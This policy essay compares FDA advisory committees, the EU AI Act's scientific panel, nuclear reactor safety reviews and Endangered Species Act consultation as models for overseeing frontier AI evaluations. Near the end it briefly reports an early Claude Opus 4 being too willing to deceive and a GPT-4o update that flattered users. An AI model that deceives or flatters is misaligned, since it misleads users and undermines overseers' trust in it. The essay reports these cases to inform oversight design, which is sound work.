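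The FDA's reviewers agreed with the majority, but Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, did not. The FDA asked Sarepta to analyse more muscle samples, in which average dystrophin rose from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level. In July Woodcock decided to approve the drug.

Ellis Unger, who headed the office that had reviewed eteplirsen, then filed a written appeal under the FDA's procedure for internal scientific disputes. The appeal went to an agency board under the acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, who agreed with Unger that the evidence was too weak. Califf, then in his first term as commissioner, had the final decision, and he deferred to Woodcock. The FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September 2016 on condition that Sarepta run a trial to confirm the benefit. The original deadline for that trial passed in 2021 without a result.

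The committee had no part in this after April, and the FDA did not reconvene it to look at the new samples. As a staff member, Unger could force the commissioner to settle his objection in writing, a right the outside advisers did not have. Many advisers would like something close to it. The Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm* cites a survey of more than 400 committee members in which 94% wanted the FDA to develop a process for explaining decisions that go against their advice.

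### Aducanumab, 2020–21

The FDA also overrode a nearly unanimous committee on aducanumab, a Biogen drug that clears amyloid plaques from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen halted two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. After examining more data, the company concluded that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial, although the other still showed no benefit.

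In November 2020 the FDA asked the committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes.

On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab through accelerated approval, a route it had not put to the committee. The decision rested on the theory that clearing plaques was reasonably likely to help patients, although FDA staff had told the advisers at the meeting that they were not using plaque in this way. Three committee members resigned within days. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, who is also a co-author of the Daval study, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". The FDA published a detailed response to the committee's concerns, which Craven described as an exception to its usual practice.

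In April 2022, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only in clinical trials, so few patients received it. That December, a congressional investigation reported that the approval process was "rife with irregularities". Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024.

It is unclear how much the committee's vote contributed to this outcome, because Medicare reviewed the evidence itself. But the vote put experts' doubts on the public record before Medicare, which had its own power to refuse coverage, made its decision. Published advice about an AI model would probably have less of this kind of indirect influence, because no single buyer controls whether most of a developer's users get access to the model.

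### Fewer meetings, then a revival

Daval and colleagues counted 50 FDA committee meetings on human drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted seven meetings in 2025, and that the FDA went against the committee's vote after three of them. The FDA approved UroGen's Zusduri, for bladder cancer, and GSK's Blenrep, for multiple myeloma, after negative votes. It rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603, a treatment for slipped discs, after a positive one.

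Three departures in seven meetings is a rate of 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024, but the sample is too small to show a change of attitude. If the underlying rate were still 16%, three or more departures in seven meetings would occur about 9% of the time. The fall in the number of meetings is much clearer. Across all its committees, including those for devices and vaccines, the FDA held 38 meetings in 2024 and 11 by early November 2025, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *FDA Advisory Committees* (2025).

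Some of the decline was deliberate. In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, said of meetings on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed." He considered them redundant and a lot of work for both sides. No committee examined a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026.

Meanwhile the FDA held "expert panels" on subjects such as hormone therapy for menopause. The speakers gave short individual presentations without deliberating or voting, and the FDA did not screen them beforehand for conflicts of interest. *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026) summarises an article in which Daval and Kesselheim argued that the agency was "soliciting advice after it has decided what to do". They thought a court might find the panels unlawful under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires open meetings when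 an agency seeks a group's advice. Kanter thought the panels were probably unlawful but doubted that anyone had enough to gain from suing.

The committees returned in earnest after the officials who had curtailed them left in the spring of 2026. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, had said publicly that he wanted more meetings. Over the next few months:

- On 18 June, advisers unanimously supported a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had declined to review earlier in the year, according to Alvarado (2026), in *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*.
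- In July, a narrow majority favoured letting specialised pharmacies make four peptides that the FDA had banned over safety concerns three years before. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, noted the lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or worked.
- On 29 July, advisers voted against Capricor's cell therapy for heart disease caused by Duchenne, as Fidler (2026), in *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*, reported.
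- The next day the same committee backed Replimune's melanoma drug, which the FDA had twice rejected.
- In September, a panel supported Grail's blood test for many cancers but warned against using it to replace recommended screening, according to Kelly (2026), in *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers’ backing*.

The FDA also began a national search for new members in September. But the revival depends on the preferences of whoever runs the agency, and the agency's leadership changed again within weeks. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that the FDA had another acting commissioner by 1 December.

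### Influence and agreement

The FDA's 88% agreement with its advisers does not mean that the advice changed its decisions, because two competent groups who read the same trial data will often reach the same conclusion separately. Daval and colleagues offered three explanations for the agreement: the advisers persuade the FDA, they predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA arranges the meeting to favour the answer it wants.

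Cases in which the FDA had taken a position before the meeting are more informative. It had rejected Replimune's drug in July 2025 and again in April 2026, and its scientists still had concerns when the committee met (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*). The advisers voted 10–3 that the trial's results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful" (Carey, *Replimune's RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom*). The FDA approved the drug a week later.

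The committee seems to have influenced the decision, though new leaders had taken over between the second rejection and the meeting. They may already have leaned towards approval and wanted public support for overruling their own scientists. Even then, the committee would have had some effect, because a 10–3 vote makes the decision easier to defend.

The FDA can agree with a committee without having been influenced by it, as may have happened with Capricor's therapy. The committee concluded that the company had not proved a benefit, and in November the FDA rejected the therapy. Any later study will count this as agreement. But *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the FDA blamed "serious data integrity violations", so it might have rejected the therapy however the committee had voted. Committees probably change some decisions, but nobody has a good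 estimate of how many.

The bigger weakness is that the FDA chooses when to consult a committee. Figures on how often it agrees with its committees leave out the drugs that never went to one, which by 2021 were the great majority of new approvals. The FDA can also decline to consult a committee again when it already knows the committee's view. In 2021 it authorised a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine for the general public without reconvening its vaccine committee, which had declined to endorse that step a few months earlier. Officials who expect unwelcome advice have a reason not to seek it, even though outside advice would often be most useful in those cases.

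Congress could narrow this discretion and make the advice harder to avoid without making votes binding. It could set criteria for referral, require the FDA to reconvene a committee when important new data arrive, and require a written reply to every negative vote. The FDA's response on aducanumab shows that such replies are feasible.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further by letting experts raise concerns without being asked. It provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission selects up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI developers.

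The panel answers requests for advice, but it can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" on its own initiative. It may do so if it has reason to suspect one of two things:

- a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level;
- a model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", a category that carries stricter duties.

The alert must set out the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, but it does not bind the developer. The Commission may respond by demanding documents or evaluating the model, and can ultimately require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. CAISI's testers, by contrast, do not advise a body that can stop a model. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers apply from August 2026.

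An FDA committee has no comparable way to open a discussion of a drug against the agency's wishes, but it receives the company's trial data and the FDA's own analysis before it votes. The EU panel has no direct right to test a model. It can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer on its behalf, but if the Commission refuses, the experts may have only public research to rely on. They will therefore find it easier to raise an alarm about a model already in use than about one not yet released, and the developer need not delay a release while they deliberate.

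The Commission also keeps much of the freedom the FDA has. Under the Act, it "may" use its powers after an alert, and the article on alerts does not require it to publish a reply. If it does nothing, the public may learn less than it did about aducanumab, on which the committee at least voted in public.

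## The case for a compulsory public report without a veto: nuclear reactor reviews

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must consult outside experts even when it expects unwelcome advice. Under the Atomic Energy Act, every application to build or run a commercial power reactor must go to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which has up to 15 members. The committee's report must be public, apart from any classified information. But the committee cannot refuse a licence, because that decision belongs to the NRC's five commissioners, whom the president appoints.

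Compulsory consultation removes the freedom the FDA has to choose when to consult. Publication also makes a warning harder to ignore, because Congress, local residents and the courts can read it. As at the FDA, accountable officials still decide, so the committee can raise a doubt without halting the project. Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, told the commissioners in June 2026, "We are not a gate that you have to go through," and called the committee a "fact finding filter" (NRC, *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2026).

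### How an application moves through the NRC

On the traditional route, a company needs a construction permit first and an operating licence later, once it has finished the design. The main steps are similar each time, according to Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, a Columbia University study:

1. The company applies, and the NRC decides whether to accept the application for review.
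2. The NRC's staff compare the design with the regulations and write a draft safety evaluation.
3. The committee questions the company and the staff, mostly in open meetings, and publishes a letter with its conclusions and any recommendations.
4. The staff publish a reply to the recommendations and complete the safety evaluation.
5. After an environmental review and up to two hearings, the commissioners decide.

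The committee used to do most of its work after the staff had finished their draft, but it now starts as soon as the NRC accepts an application. The staff check the application chapter by chapter for compliance with the rules. The committee instead starts from what any reactor must do to be safe, which is to control the heat it generates, remove that heat and contain its radioactive material. It then considers whether the whole design would do these things. Members can say what they like in meetings, but the committee "speaks only through its published letter reports", according to an NRC transcript from July 2026.

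### When the experts disagree

If the committee recommends a change, the staff must either make it or explain publicly why they think it unnecessary. Most FDA advisers in the survey of committee members wanted something similar. If the committee and the staff still disagree, the commissioners decide.

NRC employees have their own ways to dissent. An employee whose signature is required on a document can withhold it and file a written "non-concurrence", which managers have to answer. An employee who objects to a decision the agency has already made can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of people who did not work on the decision then examines the objection, and the employee can appeal the result. The NRC has occasionally asked the reactor committee to act as that panel. It did so in 2000, when the engineer Joram Hopenfeld objected to the agency's treatment of cracked steam-generator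 tubes, and the committee found that some of his points deserved more work.

Unlike the committee's letters, staff dissents do not automatically become public. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking the NRC for non-concurrences, which are formal staff dissents, as part of an inquiry into the agency's overhaul of its rules. Congress may therefore have to request these documents to learn of serious doubts among the NRC's own engineers.

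### The Fermi reactor, 1956–66

Congress created this system because of a dispute over one reactor. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities that included Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. A fast breeder produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, and this one, later called Fermi 1, would use liquid sodium as coolant. The application went to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

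The AEC already had a reactor safeguards committee, but the committee had no basis in statute and its reports were internal. Edward Teller, who had led its predecessor, later said that group had been about as popular, and as necessary, as a traffic cop. The committee had reason to be cautious about Fermi, because a small experimental fast reactor in Idaho had partly melted two months before the company applied. It told the AEC that there was too little information to be sure Fermi could run at this site without endangering the public. It also doubted that the company could settle the matter on its proposed schedule, and recommended that the AEC expand its own experiments first.

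Commissioner Thomas Murray told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about these conclusions. The committee demanded the report, but the AEC offered it only if members kept it confidential, and they refused. The AEC also turned down a request for it from the governor of Michigan. In August 1956 it voted 3–1 to issue the construction permit, with Murray against. The permit was conditional, since the company had agreed to carry out tests and would have to resolve the safety concerns before it could get an operating licence.

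Senator Clinton Anderson then had the Joint Committee's staff study the AEC's procedures. The AEC argued that publication would make its advisers less candid. The staff replied that experts were unlikely to change their findings just because the public would read them. At hearings in March 1957, Hubert Yount, an insurance executive, warned that public controversy might discourage people from serving on the advisory committee. But insurers and reactor manufacturers generally supported giving the committee a formal role.

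Congress did so later that year. The new law made the committee a statutory body, required it to review every application for a power reactor, made its reports public, and required public hearings. These provisions were part of the Price-Anderson Act, whose main purpose was to limit what reactor owners would have to pay after an accident. Because this limit weakened one incentive to be careful, the Joint Committee argued in its report that Congress should do everything it could by statute to make reactors safe. The same reasoning applies to AI developers, whose assets already limit what they could pay after a catastrophe.

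Michigan labour unions challenged the Fermi permit. A federal appeals court agreed with them in 1960 that the AEC should have made a firm finding of safety before letting construction begin. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by 7–2 in June 1961, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers*. It held that the AEC could allow construction on a preliminary finding, as long as it made a full safety finding before the reactor operated. The majority said the company was building at its own risk. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, doubted that regulators would be free to say no after a company had spent millions. The ruling did not make the committee's advice binding.

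The NRC still postpones some questions in this way. In November 2025 the committee supported a construction permit for another sodium-cooled fast reactor, TerraPower's plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, although the company had not finished the detailed design. ACRS's *Summary Report* (2025) lists issues the committee wanted the NRC to examine closely before the plant operates, including sodium fires and proof that the passive cooling works.

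The 1957 law soon proved too broad. The AEC read it as covering every amendment to a permit or licence, and reactors need many small amendments during construction and operation. In 1962 Congress narrowed the requirement, and the committee now reviews an amendment only if the commissioners think it advisable. Frank Gifford, the committee's chairman at the time, did not want it to check every minor detail. He did want it to keep seeing substantial changes, because he thought even fairly small ones could affect safety in ways that nobody yet understood well.

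Fermi 1 received its operating licence in 1963. On 5 October 1966 a loose zirconium plate inside the reactor vessel blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The reactor was running well below full power, and the operators shut it down. Nobody was hurt and no dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped from the plant. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed in 1972.

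The accident shows that a partial meltdown was a realistic possibility, but it does not prove that the committee was right in 1956. The committee had said that the evidence was inadequate, which was true whether or not the reactor later failed. It did not predict a loose plate. One of its main fears was that melting fuel could set off a surge of power violent enough to break the containment, and in 1966 the fuel melted without such a surge. The accident also shows the limits of the 1957 rules, because Fermi 1 got its operating licence under them and the reviews still failed to prevent the accident. The better argument for the rules is that the AEC had hidden a serious warning from Congress and the state's governor, which would have been wrong even if Fermi 1 had run perfectly.

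### What the letters have changed

Bowen and colleagues concluded that the committee has improved reactor safety without adding much to licensing times. An early example is the Piqua reactor in Ohio, which was to use an unusual organic coolant. In 1959 the committee said it could not consider the project free of undue public hazard unless the plant had a stronger containment system, and the applicant agreed to add one. The committee had no veto, but its opinion was public, and the applicant still needed a licence from the agency that had just read it.

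The clearest recent case is NuScale's small modular reactor. In 2020 the committee concluded that the company could build and run the design safely, but it also listed several issues that might pose significant risks and asked to review them again. One involved boron, which operators dissolve in the cooling water to absorb neutrons and control the chain reaction. In some accidents, water with too little boron could collect, flow into the core and restart the chain reaction. When NuScale applied in 2022 for approval of a more powerful version, it had changed the design to address the committee's concerns. The committee later recommended approval.

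Such changes are uncommon. An early site permit approves a location before a company applies to build there. The NRC has issued six since 2000, and the committee recommended staff action on only one, for Grand Gulf in Mississippi. The committee wanted a clearer account of the danger from explosions in transport accidents on the Mississippi River. The staff asked the company for more analysis and put the results in the final safety evaluation.

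By the committee's own count, the NRC had adopted or would adopt about 85% of the committee's recommendations from the 2023 fiscal year in full, and the rest in part. This is better evidence of influence than the FDA's 88% agreement rate, because the committee recommends things the staff have not yet done. But the figure is still hard to interpret, because the committee and the staff talk throughout a review. Members may hold back recommendations they expect the staff to reject, and the staff may fix other problems before the committee writes its letter. Bowen and colleagues also relied partly on interviews with current and former committee members, and Meserve is a former NRC chairman, so their account is probably sympathetic.

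The record also offers little evidence about serious conflict. Bowen and colleagues acknowledged that today's reviews lack the drama and impact of the Fermi dispute. If the NRC accepts almost all of the committee's advice at least in part, few modern cases show what happens when the committee thinks a reactor is dangerous but the commissioners want to license it.

### Fewer questions for the committee

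Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025 to speed up nuclear licensing, directed the NRC to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the minimum the law requires. It also required the committee's reviews of permits and licences to focus on issues that are truly novel or noteworthy. It did not specify who should identify these issues or how.

The president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, so the committee still has to report on every new reactor application. Reviews required only by the NRC's own regulations have been easier to drop. The committee had reviewed all 89 licence renewals the NRC had approved by July 2025, but the NRC cited the order when it exempted the Perry and Clinton plants from this requirement. Bowen and colleagues thought that routine renewals no longer need a committee review, but objected to an agency excusing itself from its own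 regulations. Anyone drafting a similar rule for AI would have good reason to put the duty to consult in the statute.

A single committee member now also screens each document and recommends whether the others should review it. In November 2025, for example, a member advised against reviewing X-energy's method for sizing an emergency planning zone because the committee had already reviewed another company's similar approach, according to the ACRS summary. When the committee reviews a whole reactor, members still consider whether the overall argument for its safety holds together, but they examine only the unfamiliar parts in depth. NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026), on X-energy's planned Long Mott plant in Texas, cites a committee report of this kind from 16 October.

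On 12 November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that puts this narrower role into its regulations, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Halnon supported it. The change is defensible, since a tenth copy of an approved design needs less outside scrutiny than the first. Bowen and colleagues accepted this argument, although they found that the committee's reviews took only about 3 to 11% of total licensing time.

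Bowen and colleagues cared more about who decides which cases to skip. Several recent proposals would repeal the duty to review every application, and most would let the commissioners choose which ones to send for review. The commissioners would probably rely on the advice of their technical staff, who may prefer not to have outsiders examine their work. The commissioners may also worry about their jobs, since President Trump dismissed one in 2025 without giving a cause. Bowen and colleagues therefore wanted Congress to let the committee itself decide which reviews to decline. William Kennedy, a lawyer for General Electric, had made the same argument at the 1962 hearings, saying that if the staff could choose, people would question whether the committee was a check on them. The FDA's declining use of its own committees suggests that his concern was justified.

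So far the narrower reviews have still produced some useful public criticism. In a July letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the ACRS generally supported the NRC's rewriting of its rules but warned that removing prescriptive requirements could create new safety vulnerabilities. For instance, it noted that draft guidance on choosing sites did not make clear whether a company's worst-case calculation had to include a runaway chain reaction that the shutdown system failed to stop.

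A letter the committee drafted in March puts less pressure on companies because it does not name them. In the letter, which a member read aloud at a meeting transcribed in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026), the committee warned that some applicants were changing or deleting basic design criteria without enough technical justification. It thought this could make an accident more likely. Dave Petti, the committee's vice chairman, told the commissioners in June that it had kept the lessons general "to both protect the innocent and the guilty". People who live near the proposed reactors do not know which companies he meant, though the NRC's staff presumably do.

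### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 proposes a compulsory pre-release evaluation that would give CAISI a role much like the reactor committee's. The evaluation would apply only to the most capable models, and only once CAISI had the staff and expertise for it. CAISI would test what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains in the product as deployed. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded.

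A new version of a model would need another evaluation only if it crossed a set threshold. In 1962 Congress dealt with the problem of when to require another review for reactors. The problem is probably harder for AI, because developers update models often and a small change in training can affect behaviour in unexpected ways.

OpenAI gave two reasons for keeping CAISI's role limited. It wanted several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper", and it thought a young agency should take on new duties gradually. It did propose some outside pressure on developers, by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation. But the ban would cover only unevaluated systems, and OpenAI did not say that a bad result should also rule out a sale.

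OpenAI's blueprint differs from the nuclear system in two important ways. CAISI would advise the developer, whereas the reactor committee advises a regulator that can refuse approval. The committee also publishes its own letters, while the blueprint would have the developer disclose what CAISI found. The developer could report those findings accurately and still choose which ones to emphasize.

In a provision-by-provision review for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan wrote that "mandatory" in the blueprint's section on evaluations comes to mean something closer to "advisory". She compared CAISI's proposed role to that of a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure requirement. A developer that disagreed with a finding would face bad publicity before release and possible liability afterwards. Khan thought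 this workable for most of the framework but weakest for catastrophic risks, because a lawsuit cannot undo a disaster and disclosure does not stop a release that CAISI warned against.

Her other objections concern gaps that better drafting could partly fill:

- OpenAI did not define "severe risk", although the duties to evaluate models, protect whistleblowers and accept liability all depend on it. Khan pointed out that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still has no settled definition of an incident.
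- Developers could redact their transparency reports to protect security and trade secrets, and nobody would check what they had removed. She suggested filing an unredacted copy with a regulator.
- The blueprint would displace state laws on the same risks. If Congress did this before CAISI's methods existed, neither the states nor the federal government would have a working system for some years.
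- Annual audits would fall to private firms, few of which can yet do the work. With only about five frontier developers, Khan thought the government might be able to assess them itself, sooner and more independently.

She also questioned the plan to develop CAISI's methods jointly with the companies it would test. Congress could solve the state-law problem fairly easily by keeping those laws in force until CAISI was ready. But a power to stop dangerous releases is incompatible with OpenAI's decision to leave every release to the developer, however the law is drafted. Khan recognised that one benefit of this decision is that it avoids putting a single government censor between a company and the public.

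OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that CAISI could help prevent harm before it occurs, with less reliance on accountability afterwards. That aim fits poorly with the blueprint, under which CAISI could prevent harm only by persuading the developer.

### Whether publicity would be enough

Developers sometimes act on unwelcome findings without being ordered to. In 2025 the research group Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, because the model was too willing to deceive. Anthropic trained the model further, published Apollo's advice when it launched the final version, and said it had largely dealt with the problem. This is roughly how OpenAI's blueprint is meant to work. But Anthropic chose to commission the test and publish the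 result, and readers had to rely heavily on its word that the final version was better.

In a second case from 2025, public pressure worked on a company that had discounted a warning. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that an update to GPT-4o behaved slightly oddly, but the company released it because other results looked good. Users quickly noticed that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Publicity worked because customers could easily see the fault and disliked it, and because OpenAI could undo the release.

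None of those conditions holds reliably for the dangers CAISI tests for. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, the likely victims are strangers, and an ordinary customer has no reason to stop using it. A report that a model is exceptionally good at hacking may even attract buyers, since security firms want that ability. A company that expects a rival to release something similar soon has a reason to ignore the warning, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it after release.

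The most alarming findings would be the hardest to publish. A detailed account of how a model helped testers plan an attack could help an attacker, so CAISI would have to withhold much of it. Secrecy causes trouble even in nuclear licensing, where most of the hazards are familiar. Over four recent fiscal years, about 55% of the reactor committee's meetings were fully open, 38% were partly closed to protect companies' proprietary information, and 7% were closed. Petti told the commissioners about one application in which the company had marked everything proprietary, so members had to view material on a screen and could not discuss it in the open meeting. He called the resulting letter one of the most difficult the committee had written. An AI evaluator could still publish its conclusion and the general type of danger, but outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the developer's reply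 was adequate.

Other institutions would give a public warning some force. If a developer ignored CAISI's advice and people were hurt, the report would be strong evidence against the company in court. Large customers and insurers might ask for the report before signing a contract. The government might also act on it, and an export-control order based on a published CAISI finding would be easier to defend than the one Anthropic received in June 2026. Publicity would probably improve the behaviour of companies that care about their reputations or fear the government. It would have the least effect on a company that is short of money, confident that the testers are wrong, or racing a competitor.

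Reactor companies have much less freedom to ignore a critical letter, because it becomes part of the application's official record, opponents can use it at a hearing, and the company cannot build without the NRC's consent. Congress could bring the AI version closer to this by having CAISI publish its own reports and requiring a named official to answer each one before the model is released. To match the NRC, that official would also need the power to block the release.

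## The case for a finding that binds: consultation under the Endangered Species Act

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 attaches legal consequences to experts' findings, an alternative to giving an official the power to block a release. Under section 7, a federal agency must consult government biologists if its plan, such as building a dam or approving a pesticide, may affect a protected species. The agency keeps the final decision, but if the biologists find that the plan would endanger a species' survival, the agency cannot in practice lawfully proceed without changing the plan or getting an exemption.

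The argument for a binding finding starts with the acting agency's incentives. An agency whose job is to build waterways or approve pesticides wants to finish its projects, and it usually employs fewer biologists than the reviewer, so it has reason to disregard advice that doesn't bind it. Requiring a license from the reviewer would prevent that, but it would also give the reviewer control over the whole project. A binding finding gives the reviewer's biologists power only over the harm they understand, and the agency still decides everything else.

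### From "may affect" to a biological opinion

Section 7 covers any action that a federal agency authorises, funds or carries out, according to the consultation rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interagency Cooperation*. It therefore applies to a private company's project only when the project needs a federal permit or federal money. It does not cover actions over which the agency has no discretion. The Fish and Wildlife Service (FWS) reviews effects on most land and freshwater species. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) covers most marine species, and fish such as salmon that migrate between rivers and the sea.

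The procedure has five main steps:

1. The acting agency considers whether its plan "may affect" a listed species (one the government has formally classed as endangered or threatened) or its officially designated critical habitat. If the agency sees no effect, it can proceed without consulting anyone.
2. If there may be an effect, the agency usually begins with informal consultation, in which the biologists can suggest changes. The process ends here if the agency concludes that the plan is "not likely to adversely affect" the species and the biologists agree in writing.
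3. Otherwise formal consultation begins. The agency supplies the best available data, and the biologists add the project's expected effects to the pressures the species already faces.
4. The biologists issue a biological opinion, which states whether the action is likely to jeopardise a species or ruin its critical habitat. If it is, they must propose a workable alternative or state that they know of none.
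5. The agency decides whether and how to proceed. After a jeopardy finding it must tell the biologists what it has decided, and if it cannot comply with section 7 it may apply for an exemption.

Time limits apply to the main stages, and during consultation the agency may not make irreversible commitments that would rule out a safer alternative.

The first step is weak because the acting agency alone decides whether its plan has any effect. The wildlife agencies can ask it in writing to consult, but the regulations give them no way to compel it. Enforcement depends largely on lawsuits, which the Act lets members of the public bring.

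The biologists must reach a conclusion even when data are missing. They can ask for more time and for further studies, which the acting agency or the permit applicant must pay for. If the agency refuses an extension, the biologists must base their opinion on the evidence they have.

### What jeopardy means

Under the regulations, an action jeopardises a species if it would reasonably be expected "to reduce appreciably the likelihood of both the survival and recovery" of that species in the wild by reducing its reproduction, numbers or distribution. Recovery means improvement to the point where the species no longer needs the Act's protection. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that the biologists must consider the chance of recovery as well as survival.

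The test concerns the fate of the species, so the significance of the deaths a project causes depends on the size of the population. Killing 20 animals would almost certainly jeopardise a species with a population of 40, but almost certainly not one with a population of 200,000. For cases in between, the biologists have to judge what counts as "appreciably", because the definition contains no number.

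After a jeopardy finding, the biologists look for a reasonable and prudent alternative, a changed version of the action. It has to satisfy four conditions:

- it serves the action's intended purpose;
- the agency has the legal authority to carry it out;
- it is economically and technologically feasible;
- the wildlife agency believes it would avoid jeopardy.

The biologists must use the acting agency's expertise when they look for alternatives, and must show the agency a draft of the opinion if it asks. An adverse finding therefore often includes a version of the project that the agency can lawfully build.

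### Permitted harm and second reviews

Many projects kill a few protected animals without threatening the species. Section 9 of the Act generally prohibits anyone from killing, injuring or capturing an endangered animal, which the Act calls "take". If the biologists conclude that a project, or an alternative to it, can lawfully proceed, they address accidental deaths in an incidental take statement issued with their opinion.

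The statement specifies how much harm the biologists expect and the conditions for limiting and reporting it. The conditions can require only minor changes to the project. As long as the agency and any permit holder obey the conditions, the harm covered by the statement is lawful.

A favourable opinion can also lapse. If the agency still has discretionary control over the action, it must reopen consultation when:

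- the project harms more animals than the statement allows;
- new information reveals effects that the biologists did not consider;
- the agency changes the project in a way that causes a new effect;
- the government lists a new species or designates new habitat that the project may affect.

The second and third events would be common in AI. Developers modify models after release, and users discover abilities that nobody tested for.

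### Why agencies follow the opinion

The acting agency can legally reject a biological opinion, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) shows why it rarely does. The case concerned the Klamath Project, a federal irrigation scheme in Oregon and California. In 1992 the FWS concluded that the project was likely to jeopardise two fish species, the Lost River sucker and the shortnose sucker. As an alternative, it proposed maintaining minimum water levels in two reservoirs. The Bureau of Reclamation, which ran the project, agreed to comply.

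Ranchers and irrigation districts that stood to lose water sued over the opinion. The government replied that they were blaming the wrong agency, because the Bureau had made the decision and the FWS had only advised it. The Court unanimously rejected this argument. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the opinion had a "powerful coercive effect" on the Bureau, and that the FWS was well aware of the "virtually determinative effect" of its opinions.

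The opinion's effect has two sources. An agency that obeys the incidental take statement has legal protection if the project kills protected animals. If it ignores the statement, it loses that protection and its employees may face fines or prison. Section 7 also requires the agency to ensure that its action is not likely to jeopardise a species. If it rejects the opinion and someone sues, it has to defend its own view of the biology against that of the government's specialists.

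Agencies occasionally win such cases. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the Interior Department go ahead with an oil lease sale off Alaska without adopting all the measures NMFS had recommended to protect whales, because the department had taken other reasonable precautions. A court can still fault an agency for following an opinion if the opinion has obvious defects.

*Bennett* also let people harmed by the reviewer's findings challenge them in court. The ranchers could argue that the FWS had no good evidence for its water levels. Scalia thought the Act required the use of the best data partly to prevent economic harm from officials "zealously but unintelligently pursuing their environmental objectives". An AI developer would presumably want the same right against an evaluator whose findings could stop a release.

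A recent rule, due to take effect in September 2026, will weaken one of the two sources. The wildlife agencies have treated serious damage to habitat as prohibited "harm" if it killed or injured animals, for example by preventing them from breeding. Under the new rule, habitat damage alone will no longer count, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's summary, *FWS and NMFS Finalize Rescission of ESA “Harm” Definition*. Agencies whose projects only damage habitat may therefore have less need for an incidental take statement, though their section 7 duties stay the same.

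### How rarely the biologists find jeopardy

Malcom and Li (2015), in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision*, examined all 88,290 section 7 consultations that the FWS recorded from January 2008 to April 2015. Only 6,829 were formal, and two of those ended in a jeopardy finding. Neither finding stopped a project, though opponents of section 7 often describe it as a law that stops projects. Malcom and Li both worked for Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group.

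Older figures were higher. Truthdig's *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service Does Very Little* cites a tally from 1991 with 350 jeopardy findings. NMFS's records from 2000 to mid-2017 fall between the two:

| Records | Consultations | Jeopardy findings | Share of consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tally from 1991 | 73,560 | 350 | 0.5% |
| FWS, 2008 to April 2015 | 88,290 | 2 | 0.002% |
| NMFS, 2000 to mid-2017 | 24,893 | 72 | 0.3% |

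The NMFS records also include the acting agencies' predictions. NMFS agreed with the agencies about the effect on a species 79% of the time. When the two disagreed, the acting agency had underestimated the harm in 71% of cases. In 22 of the 72 consultations that ended in jeopardy findings, the acting agency had concluded that its action would not harm a species that NMFS thought it would jeopardise. If agencies had reviewed their own plans without NMFS, those 22 actions could have gone ahead without a thorough biological analysis.

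This is fairly good evidence for using an outside reviewer, but the comparison assumes that NMFS was right whenever it disagreed with the acting agency. Nobody has systematically checked NMFS's predictions against what later happened to the species. Acting agencies were also often too cautious about work such as dredging and flood control, which led to 159 formal consultations that turned out to be unnecessary.

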